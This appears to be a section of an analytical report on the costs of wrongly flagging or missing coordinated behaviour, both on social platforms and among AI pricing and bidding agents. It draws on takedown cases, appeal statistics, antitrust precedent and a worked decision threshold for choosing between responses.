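Mannocci and colleagues point out that activists and manipulators use the same techniques to coordinate campaigns. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) lists silencing activism among the risks of detection.

In 2018 Facebook deleted the event page for a protest in Washington against the far-right Unite the Right rally. Facebook said an inauthentic organization had created the page, and it had found connections to accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. But legitimate local groups had since joined in planning and running the event, according to the digital rights group EFF (2018). Even if Facebook was right about the page's creator, it may have silenced people who had nothing to do with the deception.

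Something similar may have happened in Tunisia in 2020. *Tunisia*, an account of the episode, reports that Facebook deactivated up to 60 accounts without warning in late May. The company blamed a technical error and said it had restored the accounts, but the Guardian reported that only some had been restored. Facebook then announced that it had deliberately removed many more accounts in the country for coordinated inauthentic behavior.

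Investigators linked a Tunisian company, UReputation, to a covert campaign to influence the country's 2019 presidential election. In an essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Zahra gives Facebook's total for Tunisia and other countries as 446 pages, 182 Facebook accounts, 96 groups, 60 events and 209 Instagram accounts. Zahra also says that local musicians were unjustly banned at the same time. It is unclear whether the search for the campaign caused those bans.

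The cause is also uncertain in a Canadian case from 2020. Environmental and Indigenous organizations were planning a joint online protest against a gas pipeline. Days before the protest, Facebook locked the personal accounts of more than 200 people who could post on the organizations' pages, and the accounts stayed locked for three days. National Observer reported that Facebook said its systems had made a mistake but did not explain how. Preparations for the protest could have made the accounts look like a network, but that is an inference.

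A wrongful removal can last for months. In October 2024, Meta took down the page of the Romanian Tribune, a Christian newspaper for Romanians abroad, after its systems flagged the page's administrators for "inauthentic behavior". Meta restored the page six months later, after a conservative legal group sent a demand letter, and blamed a technical error, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

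Fans coordinate too, often on a larger scale than activists. In February 2020, fans of the Korean pop group BTS tried to break YouTube's record for views in a video's first 24 hours. YouTube removed millions of views as a precaution against bots, as Post45's *Bots and Binaries* (2023) recounts. Twitter later suspended without warning 34 accounts devoted to one member of the group, according to moonhoya's *Fans appeal to Twitter after 30 j-hope fanpages and fanbases simultaneously suspended* (2021). Twitter's reason is unknown. Another fan told MEL Magazine that Twitter had probably taken her for a bot because she posted so often and so repetitively, but Twitter never confirmed this.

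DFRLab's *K-Pop Goes Info Ops* (2018) found that many BTS fans promoted the group from multiple accounts, which Twitter prohibited if the posts were substantially similar. It concluded that these accounts were nearly impossible to tell from bots. Suspending them could be correct under Twitter's rules even though real people ran them and deceived nobody about anything important.

### What appeals say about the error rate

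X's *DSA Transparency Report* lists about 80 million automated suspensions in the EU for platform manipulation and spam between April and September 2024. Users appealed 0.3% of the English-language suspensions, and X reversed 16.4% of those it reviewed on appeal. For French-language suspensions, the figures were 7.0% and 10.3%. If every appeal got a decision, X reversed about one in 2,000 English-language suspensions and about one in 140 French-language ones.

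Neither figure is a false-positive rate. X may have been equally accurate in both languages, and more French-speaking users may have appealed. An operator with thousands of spam accounts may not appeal every suspension, and an innocent user may give up or open another account. The category also covers ordinary spam, which need not involve coordination.

Reversals are common in other kinds of moderation too. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed. That figure covers decisions under all their policies, so it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong about coordination.

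Outside review has so far provided little check on account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between EU users and platforms, received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions between June 2025 and March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). More than 5,000 were within its remit, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 of those cases. It overturned 35% of the suspensions for which it had the content. In most of the other cases it ruled for the user by default, which does not bind the platform.

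The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. That is reasonable evidence for a ban over hate speech but not over coordination, since one post can't show whether its author was working with others. A reviewer would also need to see the other accounts in the supposed network and the comparison group that made them look suspicious. Meta's Oversight Board has raised "due process concerns" about how the company bans accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

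### Lawful pricing and costly lawsuits

A wrongful antitrust case hurts the accused firm and may also hurt its customers. If a firm could be sued for matching a rival's price cut, it might not lower its own price. In *Matsushita*, the Supreme Court warned that mistaken inferences of conspiracy are especially harmful when the evidence is price cutting, because they discourage the competition the law is meant to protect.

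False accusations can also lead to long, expensive litigation. The television makers' lawsuit had lasted more than a decade when the Supreme Court ruled on it. In *Twombly*, the Court worried that the expense of discovery would push defendants to settle even weak cases. US antitrust law adds to this pressure by letting successful private plaintiffs recover three times their losses.

The long lawsuits are documented, but the lost price cuts are inferred from how firms respond to risk. They are hard to measure because nobody records the price cuts firms decide against. The inference is also limited, because a rule that penalizes two firms for raising prices together while costs fall would not necessarily deter either from cutting its price.

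### Customers of a popular model

A careless screen is most likely to falsely accuse operators that chose a popular model. In the marketplace of 1,000 agents, it would flag all 200 of the model's customers together. The size of this problem in real markets is unknown, but it was serious in the simulated Telegram network, where nearly every channel ran on the same model.

Operators could protect themselves from false accusations by changing models, but that may mean accepting a worse one. Capable models from different companies can behave alike, so switching to an equally good competitor may not make an agent look independent. Operators could also raise the temperature, but this would make bids more erratic. Either way, honest firms would sacrifice performance to look different from one another, while conspirators could add noise too and still coordinate through something the screen doesn't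 measure. These are predictions about incentives, and there is no documented case of an operator choosing a worse model for this reason.

In one documented case, an AI tool made a legitimate user look suspicious. On October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition during a national day of protest. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators could not use it for several hours. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said the cause was a tool from Anthropic's Claude that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts.

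The Claude tool was reading at about four times the normal rate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Meta's system correctly detected automated reading but responded by suspending the No Kings coalition's account. The system did not flag the coalition for coordinating with anyone, but a system that looks for coordination could make the same mistake with customers who use the same tool.

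### What missed coordination costs

Being too cautious about making accusations also harms people. In the studies of German petrol stations and Australian batteries, customers paid more where rivals used pricing or bidding software, though neither study proved an agreement. Xu and colleagues estimate that with a screening threshold of 0.905 in the Ethereum auction, five coordinated builders could take 10.6% of sellers' revenue without exceeding it, though they did not observe such a loss.

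On social platforms, covert campaigns can mislead people about how much support a candidate has. Twitter cited platform manipulation and spam when it suspended more than 300 accounts that supported Ferdinand Marcos Jr. before the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines. It acted after Rappler investigated the network, which consisted mainly of new and revived accounts. The suspensions don't show whether the accounts changed anyone's vote.

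False positives are easier to notice than missed collusion. People who lose an account usually know it and can complain, whereas a customer who pays 5% too much for petrol has no reason to suspect a cartel. A regulator that judged its screen by complaints alone would hear mostly about false positives and might make the screen too lenient.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the agents are coordinating. Let *H* be the harm a response would prevent if they are, and *C* the cost of that response if they are not. The response does more good than harm on average if

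*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, much like the civil standard of proof. A threshold of 90% implies that a wrongful action does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents. *H* includes only the harm that the chosen response would prevent, so a fine that the firms can easily afford may have a low *H* even if the coordination is very harmful. This can include harm prevented by deterring other firms.

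Suppose, using invented amounts, that coordination between A and B would cost the auctioneer 100,000 over the next year. A request for records has a 50% chance of exposing and ending the coordination, so it prevents 50,000 in losses on average. If the firms are honest, the request costs them 1,000 in staff time. While an examiner reads the records, the auctioneer could impose a rate limit, a cap on how many rounds the two agents may enter. A ban or fine would prevent the remaining 50,000 in losses, but it could ruin an honest firm's business.

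| Response | Harm prevented if A and B are coordinating (*H*) | Cost if they are not (*C*) | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for records | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Temporary rate limit | 8,000 | 4,000 | 33% |
| Ban or fine | 50,000 | 450,000 | 90% |

In the marketplace of 1,000 agents, one flag makes coordination 0.4% likely, which does not justify even a request for records. At these costs, sending a request to every flagged pair would cost honest firms about 27 million and prevent only about 4.8 million in harm. Two independent flags would raise the probability to 5.9%, which is enough to justify a request. For A and B, the auctioneer might rely on agreement that remains after accounting for their base model, or on a sudden rise in their residual correlation that no model update explains.

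**A rate limit** calls for evidence that the agents are affecting each other or acting in step in ways that common facts, schedules and models don't explain. Repeated retaliation after forced bids would qualify, as would accounts that start and stop together when no platform outage or rule change affected them. Retaliation can still be lawful tacit coordination, so a temporary limit may be justified where a penalty isn't. The limit should apply to the behavior of concern and expire unless someone renews it. In the No Kings case, Instagram could have slowed the tool's reading and left the account visible. The ninety minutes offline mattered because they fell on a day of national protest.

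Four independent flags would raise the probability of coordination to 95%, but four tests of the same bids are unlikely to be independent. If A and B use the popular model, all four flags could result from how that model usually bids. Before a ban or fine, the auctioneer needs evidence that would be very unlikely unless the two firms were connected, such as a hidden signal that an examiner has decoded, bids by A that follow B's private stock without any public clue to it, or payment records showing that one owner secretly controls both. It should also test the innocent explanations and give both firms a chance to answer. An antitrust fine generally also requires proof of an agreement or concerted practice, however likely coordination is.

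All these thresholds depend on how quickly someone can correct a mistake. If a fast appeal reduced the cost of a wrongful ban from 450,000 to 50,000, the threshold would fall from 90% to 50%. But speed isn't enough. X reports that its median response time to suspension complaints is under an hour in 26 of the 27 EU countries, and about six minutes in Germany, which leaves little time to investigate whether an account belonged to a network.

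In a market with few bidders, a ban can hurt the seller even if the accusation is right. Suppose A, B and a third firm each bid anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the seller receives the highest bid. Three independent bidders would give the seller an average of 3/4. If A and B always bid the same, the average is 2/3. If the auctioneer bans both and the third firm doesn't change how it bids, the average falls to 1/2. Banning only A or B leaves it at 2/3, so the seller gains nothing unless a new bidder replaces the banned firm. A fine, or an order to replace one of the agents, would keep both firms bidding.
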